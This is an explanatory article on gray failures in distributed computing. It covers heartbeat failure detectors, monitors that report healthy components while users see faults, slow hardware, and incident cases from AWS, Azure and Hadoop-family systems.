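# Gray failures and differential observability in large distributed computing systems

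## How a large computing system decides that one of its parts has failed

A gray failure is a fault in which a component of a computing system does not work properly for the programs or people that depend on it, while the system's own monitoring reports it healthy. Gray failures are studied in distributed systems, which are groups of computers that exchange messages over a network and together provide one service, such as a search engine or cloud storage. A component is any part that can fail by itself, such as a disk, a machine, a network link or a process (one running program). A large system has so many components that some are always broken, and the service has to keep working anyway.

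The usual remedy is to keep replicas, which are copies of a component or its data, so that the others can take over when one breaks. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, calculated how much this helps when two disks hold the same data. (Jim Gray worked at Tandem Computers, which made fault-tolerant machines. The term "gray failure" is not named after him.) A disk of the time ran for more than 10,000 hours, a little over a year, before it broke. If someone replaces a broken disk within 24 hours, the pair loses data only if the second disk breaks during that time, and Gray estimated the average time between such double failures at over 1,000 years. That estimate looks high, since exactly 10,000 hours and independent failures give about 240 years. But Tandem's field records were roughly consistent with it, showing more than five million hours, or about 570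 years, between double failures.

The gain depends on somebody noticing the first broken disk. If each disk still lasts 10,000 hours on average, but it takes a month for anyone to notice that one has broken, the second disk has 31 days in which to break. The average time until both are broken then falls from 240 years to about nine. If nobody ever notices, the pair lasts 15,000 hours on average, which is under two years and only 50% longer than a single disk.

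### Heartbeat, timeout, verdict

A failure detector is the part of a system that monitors other parts for failure. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) describes a simple version in common use. The monitored process sends a heartbeat, a short message that indicates only that it is alive, at regular intervals. When a heartbeat arrives, the detector marks the process as trusted and starts a timer of fixed length, the timeout. A newer heartbeat restarts the timer. If the timer runs out first, the detector marks the process as suspected, but a later heartbeat can change it back to trusted.

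Suppose a server sends a heartbeat every second to a detector with a three-second timeout, over a network that delivers each message in a hundredth of a second. The server sends a heartbeat at 10.00 seconds and crashes at 10.50. That last heartbeat arrives at 10.01, so the timeout expires at 13.01. Until then, the rest of the system keeps sending requests to the crashed server, for about two and a half seconds. In the worst case, the server crashes immediately after sending a heartbeat, and detection takes 3.01 seconds, the message delay plus the timeout.

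Now suppose that the server doesn't crash, but pauses at 10.20 seconds for four seconds to free unused memory. The timer still expires at 13.01 seconds, and the detector marks the server as failed even though little is wrong with it. The server resumes at 14.20 seconds, a heartbeat arrives at 14.21 seconds, and the detector clears the failure mark after 1.2 seconds.

A timeout of 1.5 seconds would halve the wait after a real crash, but a single lost heartbeat could then cause a false verdict. If the network drops one message in a thousand at random, each machine would be wrongly declared failed about every 17 minutes, or roughly one machine a second across a thousand machines. With a three-second timeout, at least two heartbeats in a row have to be lost, which happens to any one machine about once in twelve days. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the true difference is smaller.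 With a 30-second timeout, the four-second freeze would not trigger a false verdict, but a real crash would cause up to 30 seconds of failed requests. For a server that handles 200 requests a second, that is up to 6,000 failed requests, compared with 600 under the three-second timeout.

The hundredth of a second is also optimistic. Chen and colleagues pointed out that in many systems the longest message delay is orders of magnitude above the average. If the last heartbeat is slow, the final timer starts late. Their improved detector instead counts from when each heartbeat was due to be sent. If every heartbeat must arrive within two seconds of that time, detection takes at most three seconds, however slow the last heartbeat was. The basic version needs synchronized clocks on the two machines.

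Designers of real systems have mostly chosen long timeouts. *Detecting failures in distributed systems with the FALCON spy network* (Leners, Wu and colleagues, 2011) lists timeouts of 60 seconds for the Google File System and at least 12 seconds for Chubby, Google's service for coordinating other programs. Current defaults are similarly long. In Kubernetes, a program that runs other software across a cluster of machines, each machine renews its heartbeat every 10 seconds, and the cluster marks a machine "Unknown" after 50 seconds without one, according to the documentation page *Node Status*.

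### What the system does with a verdict

Once the system decides that a component has failed, it may restart the component, hand its work to a replica (failover), or stop sending it requests. All three are disruptive if the component was fine, so before acting, many systems add a second delay. Kubernetes' *Nodes* gives a default wait of five minutes between marking a machine "Unknown" and the first request to evict the work running on it. Together with the 50 seconds of silence, that makes nearly six minutes from crash to eviction.

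In October 2025, false verdicts of failure took working load-balancer capacity out of service at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Load balancers spread incoming requests over groups of servers, and AWS's rely on health checks, in which a monitor sends test requests instead of waiting for messages as a heartbeat detector does. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the health-checking system brought new machines into service before their network settings had reached them, and checks then failed on healthy load-balancer nodes. The results alternated between failing and passing, so automation repeatedly removed nodes from service and put them back. This overloaded the health-checking system and delayed its checks, and the delays triggered automatic failover that removed still more working capacity. Engineers ended the connection errors by switching off the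 automatic failover.

Kubernetes slows or stops evictions when many machines look unhealthy at once. Normally it evicts work from at most one machine every 10 seconds. When 55 percent or more of the machines in one zone look unhealthy, it slows to one every 100 seconds, or stops if the cluster has 50 machines or fewer. If every machine in every zone looks dead, the controller evicts nothing, because the fault is more likely to be in its own connection.

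### Why a slow machine looks like a dead one

No detector can always avoid these mistakes in an asynchronous system, which has no upper limit on how long a message may take or how long a machine may need for a single step. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) deals with this case.

Suppose a detector reports that a machine has crashed if no message arrives from it for a minute. The machine may have crashed at the start of that minute, or it may be running normally while its messages take 61 seconds to arrive. The detector receives nothing in either case, so it reports a crash in both, and the second report is wrong. Waiting an hour doesn't solve the problem, because a message may take an hour and a second. Sending the machine a request doesn't solve it either, because the reply may be just as late. A detector that waits forever would never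 mistake a slow machine for a crashed one, but it would also never report a crash.

In real data centres, most messages arrive quickly, but a slow reply still doesn't prove that a machine has failed. Leners and colleagues noted that normal and delayed requests can differ by several orders of magnitude. Chandra and Toueg described a timeout that grows each time a supposedly dead machine turns out to be alive. If delays have some limit, even an unknown one, the timeout eventually becomes long enough to prevent such mistakes. But adapting takes time, and a sudden burst of load can increase delays faster than the timeout grows.

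A blunter solution is for the detector to cut the power to a suspected machine before reporting it dead, so that the report is always true. Engineers call this STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head". It turns every false suspicion into a real failure, so Leners and colleagues described the choice as picking two of three goals, which are fast detection, reliable verdicts and little disruption. Their own detector, Falcon, is designed to achieve all three by placing monitors inside each layer of a machine's software and killing the smallest part necessary.

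### Four qualities of a detector

Since errors are unavoidable, Chandra and Toueg asked which errors a system can tolerate, and they described detectors by two properties. Strong *completeness* means that every working process eventually and permanently suspects every crashed process. Strong *accuracy* means that no process is suspected before it crashes. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every process or accurate by suspecting none. They proved that, as long as a majority of processes work, a group can agree on a single value even with a detector that makes mistakes forever, provided that some working process eventually notices each crash and that, from some moment on, at least one working process is not suspected by the others.

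A detector that eventually catches every failure may still be too slow for someone waiting for a web page. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection*, therefore listed two further qualities. *Timeliness* is how quickly the detector catches true failures. *Localization* is how easily its report leads to the part that needs fixing. For example, an alarm that a storage service is failing may be complete, accurate and prompt but still leave an engineer with a thousand machines to search.

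Measuring a detector's accuracy also takes more than one number. Chen and colleagues compared two detectors monitoring a healthy process. One alternates between 12 seconds of trust and 4 of suspicion, the other between 3 seconds of trust and 1 of suspicion. Both are right 75 percent of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes, which matters a great deal if each mistake triggers a failover.

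### What slow detection costs

Availability is the fraction of time for which a system does its job. Gray gave the standard formula, in which MTBF is the mean time between failures and MTTR the mean time to repair:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A large conventional system of the 1980s failed about every two weeks and took 90 minutes to recover, so it was available 99.6 percent of the time. Repair time starts at the failure, so it includes the time before anyone notices. In Gray's timeline, an operator needed only 3 of the 90 minutes to decide on a restart. By 2011, as Leners and colleagues reported, a replica could take over from an entire virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in one second, which left detection as the larger part of the outage.

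Suppose a service fails once a week and its replica needs one second to take over. If detection takes three seconds, each failure causes four seconds of downtime, and availability is 99.9993 percent, or about three and a half minutes of downtime a year. With a 60-second timeout, availability is 99.99 percent, or 53 minutes of downtime a year. If the detector misses the failure and an hour passes before a customer's complaint reaches an engineer, availability is 99.4 percent, or 52 hours of downtime a year. The failure rate and the replica's takeover time are the same in all three cases; only the detection time differs.

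For comparison, the US public telephone system has achieved the best availability in practice, 99.999 percent, or about five minutes of downtime a year, according to the project page *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*. The page adds that no system can reach that level if people must take part in every operational decision. *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) uses the formula to show that cutting repair time tenfold reduces downtime as much as making failures ten times rarer, and notes that repair time is much easier to measure.

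### The crash model

In all these examples, the failed component has stopped. This is the crash model, in which a process runs correctly until it halts. Chandra and Toueg assumed this model, and so do most failure detectors in use. It excludes Byzantine faults, in which a component may behave in any way. Gray wanted engineers to make the model true by design, using "fail-fast" modules that check their own inputs and results and stop at the first error.

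Under this model, a process is either running properly or not running, so a heartbeat is excellent evidence that it is running properly. Real processes don't always fit the model. Most run many threads, which are sequences of instructions that proceed side by side. *Gray Failure* (Huang and Li, 2024) showed one process with 233 live threads. Typically, one thread sends the heartbeats while others do the work.

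Huang and colleagues described an example from a production deployment of ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate. A ZooKeeper cluster has one leader, which handles all writes, and several followers, which elect a new leader if its heartbeats stop. A brief network problem blocked the leader's working thread while it was sending data. Because of a software defect, the thread held a lock while it waited for the network. A lock lets only one thread at a time use a piece of data, and clients could no longer write anything. The heartbeat thread did not need the lock, so the followers kept receiving heartbeats and never held an election. The leader also replied "imok" to an operator's health command.

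## Gray failure as a disagreement between a system's monitor and its users

In the ZooKeeper incident, the followers and the clients had conflicting evidence about the stuck leader, and only the followers' evidence could trigger an election. Engineers had described similar incidents for years before Peng Huang and colleagues at Microsoft precisely defined gray failure in 2017, drawing on incidents at Azure, the company's cloud business. They wrote that gray failure "is behind most cloud incidents", in a passage quoted in Adrian Colyer's review of their paper. They based this claim on first-hand experience, which is weaker evidence than a count of incidents.

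### The model and its four combinations

The definition is based on a model that Huang and Li presented again in 2024. In this model, a system has a core that does the useful work, an observer that gathers evidence about the core's health, and a reactor that acts on that evidence, for example by restarting a component. The applications that use the system are outside it, and may be websites, other systems or human operators. They gather evidence too, because they send requests and get replies that are prompt, late or wrong.

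Core, observer and application are roles, and one program can have several. A ZooKeeper follower is part of the core when it stores data and part of the observer when it listens for heartbeats. A storage service is the system for virtual machines that keep their disks on it, but it is also an application that uses the network to carry its traffic.

Differential observability is the condition in which different observers of one component reach different conclusions about its health. Gray failure is the form of it in which at least one application finds the system unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. The other combinations are more familiar:

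| | Every application finds the system working | At least one application finds it failing |
|---|---|---|
| Observer reports it healthy | Healthy, or a latent fault that has harmed nobody yet | Gray failure |
| Observer reports a fault | Fault tolerance at work, or a false alarm | Detected failure, such as a crash |

The lower left cell covers two different situations. Huang and Li label it "fault tolerance at play", as when one of two mirrored disks has failed and the other is serving every request. AWS calls the same cell "over-reaction", which better fits a detector that reports a working machine as dead because of a missed heartbeat. The model doesn't distinguish between these situations because users are content in both.

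A gray failure may affect only one of the applications that share a system. AWS's *Gray failures*, a guide for its customers, gives an example in which three applications get average response times of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds from a system whose monitor acts when the overall average passes 60. Then the first application's average rises to 70. That is 40 percent slower, perhaps enough to exceed the application's own time limit, but the overall average rises only from 53 to just under 60, so the monitor does not act. When more applications share the system, one of them can slow down even further without triggering the monitor. If 100 applications sent equal numbers of requests and each averaged 53 milliseconds, one could slow to 750 and the overall average would still be below 60.

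During an outage on October 22, 2012, AWS engineers overlooked a problem that many of their customers were having. The engineers had set a strict limit on customers' management requests, such as requests to list their running machines. They monitored the overall share of requests that the limit blocked and the number of machines that customers were starting, and both looked acceptable. But the limit affected some customers much more than others, and many struggled to manage their machines at all. According to AWS (2012), the strict limit lasted from 12:06 to 2:33 p.m., and the company later added a separate measurement for each customer to its dashboard.

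### What Azure's monitors measured and what its users met

In one Azure case, virtual machines lost their network connection but still passed as healthy. Each virtual machine sent heartbeats to an agent on the same physical computer, using calls that never left that computer, and the agent passed this information to a remote manager. The monitor therefore checked only the virtual machine's connection to its host, but customers also needed it to communicate beyond the host. *Paper Review* (2025), a summary of the 2017 paper, gives a driver bug as a possible cause of such a fault. Recovery began only when a customer complained.

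A similar error contributed to an outage in September 2026. Azure's ExpressRoute gateways connect customers' private networks to the cloud, and each gateway has redundant instances so that one can work while another restarts. During a software update, restarted instances registered as healthy before they had reloaded their routes, so the update moved on to the next instance. The false healthy status thus hid a fault and also led the update to disable the replica. According to Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026), some gateways were left with no instance that had the routes needed to direct traffic, and they recovered only after about 30 minutes, when they fell back on saved configurations. Another monitor, which measured connectivity, raised an alarm 13 minutes after the incident began.

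In a third case, a storage server was almost out of space, but the storage manager missed this because of a bug. The manager listed the server as healthy, so other machines kept sending it data until it crashed. It rebooted, the manager listed it as healthy again, and the cycle repeated. Eventually the failure detector detected the reboots and removed the server for good. The remaining servers then had to make new copies of its data, which filled them up, and the failures spread through the cluster.

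The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures*, a practitioner's critique, objects that removing a full server puts the same load on the others even if the detector is perfect. That objection is fair about removal, but a manager that detected the server was full could have stopped sending it data before the first crash.

The fourth case concerns virtual disks. Azure keeps virtual machines in one set of clusters and their disks in another, with a network between them. If a disk doesn't respond for two minutes, the software that runs the virtual machine deliberately crashes it, and the customer sees a dead machine. In *Deepview*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues analysed a year of records and attributed 52 percent of virtual machine downtime to failures of this kind. To find the cause of a crash, the compute team looked for missed heartbeats, the storage team for signs of overload, and the network team for delays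 and discarded packets. An intermittent fault gave each team only weak evidence, and tickets went back and forth between them. The 2017 paper reported that teams sometimes blamed each other because nobody had clear evidence of the cause.

Zhang and colleagues' system, Deepview, combined the crash reports with a map of which machines used which disks. If the crashed machines are in many compute clusters but all use the same storage cluster, that storage cluster is probably the cause. In one month Deepview found 100 patterns of failure, 30 of which matched no incident ticket. All 30 were real faults, although some were brief switch reboots that nobody had noticed because they affected few machines.

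One gray failure that Deepview caught began when engineers brought a new storage cluster into service with a test feature switched on by mistake. The feature marked some disks as deleted, crashing the virtual machines that used them, about ten an hour at first and never more than 28. Azure's earlier alarm threshold would have caught the failure 22 hours later.

### One faulty switch and fifty servers

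The last Azure case is about redundancy. Traffic between servers in a large data centre can pass through any of several core switches. When a switch fails completely, the network reroutes traffic through the others, and users rarely notice. But a switch stays in use if it silently drops some packets, the small units in which a network carries data. According to the blog StorageMojo, the network then resends the lost packets without changing their route, so the user waits longer.

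Suppose that one of 16 core switches is dropping packets, and that a request needs answers from 50 servers, each reached by a random path through one core switch. Each path avoids the faulty switch with probability 15/16, so the chance that at least one path crosses it is

1 − (15/16)^50 ≈ 0.96

A request that needs only one server would cross the faulty switch about 6 percent of the time.

According to the 2017 paper, a gray failure in any core switch would delay nearly every request of this kind, so adding switches can lower availability because more of them can fail. This assumes that crossing the faulty switch nearly always causes a delay. If only 2 percent of the exchanges that cross it lose a packet, each of the 50 exchanges has a 1 in 800 chance of delay, and about 6 percent of requests are delayed instead of 96 percent.

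The effect of adding switches also depends on how much of its traffic a faulty switch delays. Doubling the number of switches from 16 to 32 doubles the expected number of faulty ones but halves the traffic through each. Suppose each switch is faulty 0.1 percent of the time. If a faulty switch delays everything that crosses it, the share of delayed requests rises from about 1.5 percent with 16 switches to 2.5 percent with 32. If it delays only 2 percent of exchanges, the share is about 0.1 percent in both cases. Extra switches therefore do harm when the fault is severe and make almost no difference when it is mild, although they do protect against a crash.

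Murat Demirbas, in *Paper review. Gray Failure*, argued that this is not a problem of redundancy, because redundancy means that any one of several parts is enough, while a request that waits for 50 answers needs every path to work. That describes the request correctly, but the network's designers had added the switches as spares for each other, and the switches did serve that purpose when one crashed.

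### From a hidden fault to an outage

According to the 2017 paper, many systems go through the same stages. First a minor fault appears, and the system suppresses its effects. The fault then grows until users notice it, while the observer still reports that the system is healthy. Finally the fault brings the system down, and the observer reports it too. An intermittent fault can go through the cycle many times, and AWS notes that the order can vary. For example, a detected failure can become a masked one and then a gray one again. Demirbas concluded from this that a system should never mask a fault without recording it somewhere.

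The standard example is a memory leak, in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing it. A memory leak started the AWS outage of October 2012, which affected Elastic Block Store, the service that provides virtual disks. Each storage server ran a small agent that sent maintenance data to a collection server. Engineers had replaced a broken collection server the week before, but the new address did not reach every storage server. Some agents kept trying to contact the old server, and a bug made them use more and more memory as they did. No alarm went off because the service could tolerate missing maintenance data.

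AWS monitored the total memory in use on each storage server, but the leak triggered no alarm. An alarm level was hard to choose because these servers normally use all their memory, in constantly changing ways, to handle customers' data.

At 10:00 on Monday morning, a few virtual disks slowed down or froze. The system began to move work from the failing servers to healthy ones, but so many servers ran out of memory at once that there weren't enough healthy ones left. By about 11:00, many disks were stuck. The surge of failovers also made the cause harder to find, and engineers did not identify it until 3:10 in the afternoon. Nearly all the disks were working again by 4:15.

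Until Monday, this leak was a latent fault rather than a gray failure, because it had not affected any customers. The memory monitor raised no alarm during that time, so AWS missed the chance to fix the leak while the repair was still easy. AWS later began to track each process's memory separately, which makes a leak in a small agent easier to distinguish from normal memory use.

Azure found a different way to avoid choosing an alarm level. *RESIN* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that compares each program's memory use across all the machines that run it. The service counts how many machines fall into each band of memory use, such as 50 to 100 megabytes, and investigates when a band holds far more machines than usual. A heavy workload on one machine barely changes the count, but a leak in a new software version raises memory use on many machines. Virtual machine reboots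 caused by low memory fell 41-fold.

Other faults go straight from hidden to catastrophic. On October 29, 2025, a faulty configuration spread through Azure Front Door, a service with more than 200 sites that receive internet traffic for customers' applications. Microsoft released configurations in stages and checked the servers' health at each stage, but this one passed every check because it triggered a bug in a clean-up step that ran after the servers had reported success. By the time the servers crashed, the configuration had reached every site and replaced the "last known good" copy kept for automatic recovery.

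Before the crash, the monitors reported no fault and users experienced none, so comparing the two would have revealed nothing. Microsoft's remedy was to finish all processing of a configuration before the next stage could begin. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, say that a bad configuration now becomes apparent within 10 seconds at each stage.

### Does the term only rename poor monitoring?

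On first reading the 2017 paper, Colyer wondered whether gray failure was "just inadequate monitoring". The owner of a website, for example, can send it the kinds of requests that users send and measure the replies. Demirbas similarly objected that if engineers had written a specification of healthy behaviour, they would have seen that their detectors didn't check for it, and could have added the missing checks.

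Better monitoring would have been enough in some of the cases. A test message sent over the network would have exposed the disconnected virtual machines, and Microsoft is now changing the gateway check so that it waits for the routes to load. The 2017 paper called such failures extrinsic, meaning that a better observer would prevent them. It called others intrinsic, because no single component has enough evidence to detect them. The virtual disk crashes were intrinsic. Deepview is also a form of monitoring, but it needed information from the compute, storage and network teams together, so no team could have achieved the same result by improving its own monitor.

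The objection is weakest where nobody can define "healthy" exactly. Zhang and colleagues knew that discarded packets could crash virtual machines, but not how many discards were too many. A low threshold produced false alarms, and a high one delayed the diagnosis or missed the fault. The Paper Trail adds that engineers already collect many measurements from every machine but lack a good way to decide which combinations of them amount to a failure.

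Whether a system is working can also differ from one user to the next. In AWS's example, a response time of 70 milliseconds is fine for an application that waits up to a second, but causes a timeout in one that waits only 65 milliseconds. The 2017 paper argues that a cloud provider cannot reasonably track how every application uses a shared system. Huang and Li give further reasons, including the cost of collecting customers' data and compliance and security rules that can restrict access to it.

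Users can also be wrong about a system's health. Under the 2017 definition, one application's bad experience is enough for a gray failure, but the application may be at fault. Web services return error code 400 for requests they cannot accept, usually because the sender made a mistake, and Azure's monitoring treated these errors as senders' mistakes. In March 2026, a faulty update to a language-model service caused it to reject valid requests with the same code. Detection took 59 minutes, and Microsoft Azure attributed part of the delay to this gap in its monitoring. An alarm for every such error would mostly have reported customers' mistakes, so the company chose to watch for unusual numbers of these errors.

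Stricter health checks can make an outage worse. In September 2026, a burst of traffic in Sweden overloaded a service that several of Azure's AI products depended on. Its health check required each instance, or running copy, to connect to a database. The overloaded instances could not open new connections, so they failed the check, and automation restarted them. The database was fine, and each restart left fewer instances to handle the traffic. Engineers stopped the restarts by removing the database connection from the check, more than five and a half hours after customers were first affected. A looser check would have reported the overloaded instances as healthy, but it would have done less damage in this case.

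Unlike Colyer and Demirbas, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) argues that failure detectors cannot solve the problem at all, because different parts of a system hold different information and no detector can reconcile it within a fixed time over an asynchronous network. That rules out a perfect detector, as Chandra and Toueg's work had already done for crashes, but it doesn't show that most gray failures must stay hidden. For example, Azure's misconfigured storage cluster kept crashing virtual machines for many hours, which left plenty of time for the evidence to reach one place.

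The objection therefore explains some gray failures but doesn't make the term redundant. Calling a failure "poor monitoring" suggests that engineers should measure more, but AWS was already measuring memory in 2012. Under the 2017 definition, engineers should compare what the monitor reports with what users experience, which doesn't require a complete specification of "healthy". Huang and colleagues based their detection tool, Panorama, on that comparison.

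## Hardware and machines that slow down without stopping

A component can fail its users by answering every request correctly but far too late, which engineers call a fail-slow fault. In *Limplock*, lecture slides on a 2013 study of the same name, Thakore retells a case from Facebook in which a network card built to send a billion bits per second slowed to a thousand. Other machines kept waiting for it, and the 100-machine cluster slowed so much that it was effectively unavailable.

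A card in that state can still pass a heartbeat check. At a thousand bits a second, a 100-byte heartbeat takes 0.8 seconds to send, well within a timeout of 12 or 60 seconds, provided it doesn't have to wait behind other data. A 64-megabyte piece of a file, which the healthy card would send in half a second, takes six days.

### What slows each kind of hardware

*Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collects 114 reports of slow hardware from 14 companies, universities and national laboratories. The reports cover every major type of hardware, and the causes are often mundane.

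To read and write data, a hard disk's head has to stay above a very narrow track on a spinning platter. In one data centre, faulty cooling fans shook the racks so hard that some disks kept going into recovery mode, and their speed fell from 100 megabytes a second to 100 kilobytes. The same disks ran at full speed when engineers tested them in an office. They fixed the problem by putting vibration dampers on the screws that held the disks and replacing about a tenth of the fans.

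Solid-state drives slow down as they wear out. They store data as electric charge and read it by checking the charge against a set voltage. In a worn cell the charge is weaker, so the first read fails and the drive tries again at other voltages, up to four times in the cases operators saw. These drives also need spare space while they clear out old data, so a drive sold as one terabyte may contain one and a half. As memory chips inside the drive die, the spare space shrinks and the drive has to interrupt its users' work more often to clear space, though it still reports a capacity of one terabyte.

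Memory modules correct small errors, which takes time. When only a few addresses are bad, nobody notices the delay. In several of the reports, so many were bad that reads routinely needed correction. One module was slow because a technician in a hurry had not pushed it fully into its slot.

Processors rarely slow down without an outside cause, but they throttle (reduce their speed) when they overheat or lack power. At a site 7,500 feet above sea level, the vendor's cooling system was too weak for the altitude, so the processors throttled. One vendor spent months trying unsuccessfully to reproduce a high-altitude slowdown at its sea-level test site.

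Network hardware mostly slows down by losing packets. The sender must resend each lost packet, and TCP, the usual protocol for reliable delivery, also reduces its sending rate after a loss, so speed falls by a much larger percentage than the share of packets lost. One link that lost 1 percent of its packets fell from 1,000 megabits a second to 150. In another case, a bad cable cut a machine's connection to a hundredth of its speed for almost two months. Several organizations did not monitor cables, so engineers suspected the network cards and switches first.

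### How other faults turn into slowness

Many of these slowdowns began as another kind of fault, which the hardware or software had hidden. Gunawi and colleagues describe three ways such faults turn into slowdowns.

A part that stops can slow the parts around it. In one deployment, groups of four machines shared two power supplies. When one supply died, the other could not run four machines at full power, so all four processors dropped to half speed. The machines could no longer keep up with the search-index requests they handled. The operators could not see the health of the power supplies and needed days to find the cause.

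Brief errors can also turn into slowness, because a device usually hides them by retrying. If a disk read takes 10 milliseconds and a retry adds 100, one retry in every 10,000 reads raises the average to 10.01 milliseconds. One retry in every five reads raises it to 30 milliseconds, and the disk still hasn't returned an error. Partial damage, such as dead chips in a solid-state drive, can cause slowness as well. Gunawi and colleagues conclude that a device may hide rare errors but should report frequent ones. They concede that vendors often do the opposite. Most recent solid-state drives no longer report how much they write internally, because some customers were upset by the figure.

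A slowdown can also result from a chain of causes. In one machine, a fan died, the other fans sped up to compensate, and the added vibration slowed the disks. An engineer who examined only the disks would not find the dead fan. In another case, an operator rocking in an office chair beside a storage cluster repeatedly knocked drives out of their slots.

The reports are less good as statistics. Engineers wrote them from memory about incidents between 2000 and 2018 that were bad enough to remember, and each institution reported a given cause only once, however often it had occurred. The counts therefore show how varied the causes are, and say little about how common each one is. Of 125 causes, 45 were errors or wear inside the device and 21 were bugs in its built-in software. Another 50 lay outside the device, in its temperature, power, surroundings or configuration. (The text of the study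 puts this share at 32 percent, but the counts come to 40.)

Diagnosis took weeks or longer in about two-thirds of the cases where the time is known. Engineers found the slow part within minutes in 1 percent of all cases, within hours in 10 percent, and within days in 11 percent. It took weeks in 18 percent and months in 23 percent, and the time is unknown for the remaining 37 percent. In an earlier version of the study, in which Gunawi and colleagues had 101 reports, the share that took weeks or longer was about half. The 13 reports added later can't account for that change by themselves, so the researchers must also have revised some of the older cases, and both figures are rough.

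### One slow part and a whole cluster

The 2013 *Limplock* study, by Thanh Do and colleagues, tested what a slow part does to software built to survive crashes. They ran 56 experiments on five widely used systems, slowing one disk or network card to a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of its normal speed. They coined "limplock", modelled on "gridlock", for a system that crawls because of a slow part and cannot switch to a healthy one. According to Thakore's summary, the entire cluster could end up in limplock in four of the five systems: Hadoop, which processes large data sets; HDFS, which stores files for it; the coordination service ZooKeeper; and the database HBase.

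Hadoop already had a defence against slow machines, and the experiments showed how it fails. Hadoop splits a job into map tasks, which each process a piece of the input, and reduce tasks, which each collect results from all the map tasks. If one task falls behind the others of its job, Hadoop starts a second copy on another machine. But if a machine that ran a map task has a slow network card, every reduce task slows down, because they all need data from that machine. None of them falls behind the rest, so Hadoop starts no copies.

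The tasks waiting on the slow machine occupy healthy machines, each of which can run only a few tasks at a time. As more jobs need something from the slow machine, waiting tasks eventually fill the healthy ones. Gunawi and colleagues describe a 30-machine cluster, running a workload based on Facebook's, in which one slow card cut output from about 170 jobs an hour to one within four hours. If the slow machine had crashed instead, Hadoop would have rerun its tasks elsewhere.

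HDFS's timeouts are too coarse to catch slow machines. It sends data in 64-kilobyte packets and gives up on a machine only if a packet goes unanswered for 60 seconds. A machine that needs 59 seconds for each packet never triggers the timeout, and takes about 17 hours to deliver 64 megabytes. A slow part can also delay repairs. When HDFS had to make new copies of the data from a lost machine and one of the remaining machines had a slow card, the copying took 37 hours, 309 times as long as normal. Gray's mirrored disks were safe only because somebody replaced a broken one within a day, and a slow part extends the time before the lost copy is restored without anyone noticing.

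ZooKeeper coped with one slow follower in a 30-second experiment but not in a longer run. It should have coped best, since its leader needs only a majority of machines to confirm a write and can proceed without the slow one. But the leader kept a queue of updates for the slow follower, and in the longer run this queue filled the leader's memory. After about 100 seconds, the cluster went from 90 updates a second to 3.

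Cassandra, another database, was the exception. Do and colleagues found that operations were slow if they needed the slow machine, but the slowdown didn't spread. Cassandra removes an update from memory if the other machine hasn't responded within 10 seconds, and it uses separate threads for reads and writes, so stuck writes can't block reads.

### The arithmetic of waiting for the slowest part

Even when nothing locks up, a few slow servers can delay most requests, just as one faulty core switch could. If a share *p* of the servers is slow and a request has to wait for *n* of them, chosen at random, the chance that it meets at least one slow server is

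1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 percent of servers are slow and each request uses 100 servers, about 63 percent of requests (1 − 0.99^100) will reach at least one slow server. For 99 percent of requests to avoid slow servers, no more than about one server in 10,000 could be slow.

The formula also shows how an average over servers can hide the problem. Suppose a healthy server answers in 10 milliseconds and a slow one in a full second. The average answer takes about 20 milliseconds, which looks like a modest slowdown, but the average request takes about 640 milliseconds because most requests include a slow server.

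A system can reduce the effect of slow hardware by waiting for fewer responses. *Perseus* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes storage clusters at the Chinese cloud company Alibaba that keep three copies of all data. In most of these clusters, a write finishes only when all three copies are stored, so one slow drive among the three delays every write. A read needs only one copy, so it uses the slow drive a third of the time.

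### Why a fixed limit fails

The obvious way to catch a slow component is to raise an alarm when its response time passes a limit. One operator in *Fail-Slow at Scale*, whose servers normally respond in 10 to 20 milliseconds, sets the limit at 10,000 times that, or 100 to 200 seconds. The operator reports few mistakes and says that a failing server often becomes that slow within minutes or hours. But a server that stays only 100 times slower than normal never triggers the alarm.

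Lower limits create a different problem, because healthy hardware slows down under load and can exceed them. Lu and colleagues tried a limit of 45 microseconds on one solid-state drive, and within 20 minutes the drive exceeded it three times, reaching 65 microseconds. Each time, it was writing more data. Their engineers could have set a separate limit for each drive model and workload, but the tuning would have taken too long.

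Writes to one slow hard disk at Alibaba took two to almost four times as long as writes to the average disk in the same machine, but the number of operations it completed per second looked normal. Engineers noticed the problem only because the machine was receiving unusually few writes. The software that spreads work across machines had begun to avoid that machine because so many requests to it needed a retry. This software had in effect detected and masked the fault, but it had not been set up to report it.

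### Judging a machine by its peers

A busy hour slows all the machines that share a workload, but a fault usually slows only one, so detectors compare each machine with others that do the same work. *IASO* (Panda, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2019) describes one such detector from Nutanix, which sells storage clusters. It needs only the numbers of successful and timed-out requests to each peer, which the programs in a cluster already count.

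Every five seconds, each program updates a score for each of its peers, from 1 (healthy) to 100 (very slow). It divides the peer's timeouts by the peer's responses and caps the ratio at 10 percent. The score doubles if the ratio is 10 percent, grows by a tenth if it is 1 percent, and falls by about 4 points if there were no timeouts.

A peer that times out on 10 percent of requests or more therefore goes from a score of 1 to 100 in 35 seconds. At a steady 1 percent, the increase takes about four minutes. But if a peer with a low score has timeouts in one interval and none in the next, the 4-point drop cancels the increase, so scattered timeouts never accumulate in the score.

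IASO then takes each program's scores from the last ten minutes and finds the value that 70 percent of them exceed. This value is high only if the program's peers scored it as slow for most of that time. A clustering algorithm then groups similar values and flags a program whose value is far from the rest, with at most one program flagged at a time.

Nutanix ran IASO on 39,000 machines and caught 232 slow ones in seven months, a rate of 1.02 percent a year. Before IASO, slow parts had caused more than 25 complete outages among its customers. Afterwards they caused two major outages, and IASO had missed the slow part in both cases. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but IASO plausibly helped because it isolates a slow machine within minutes.

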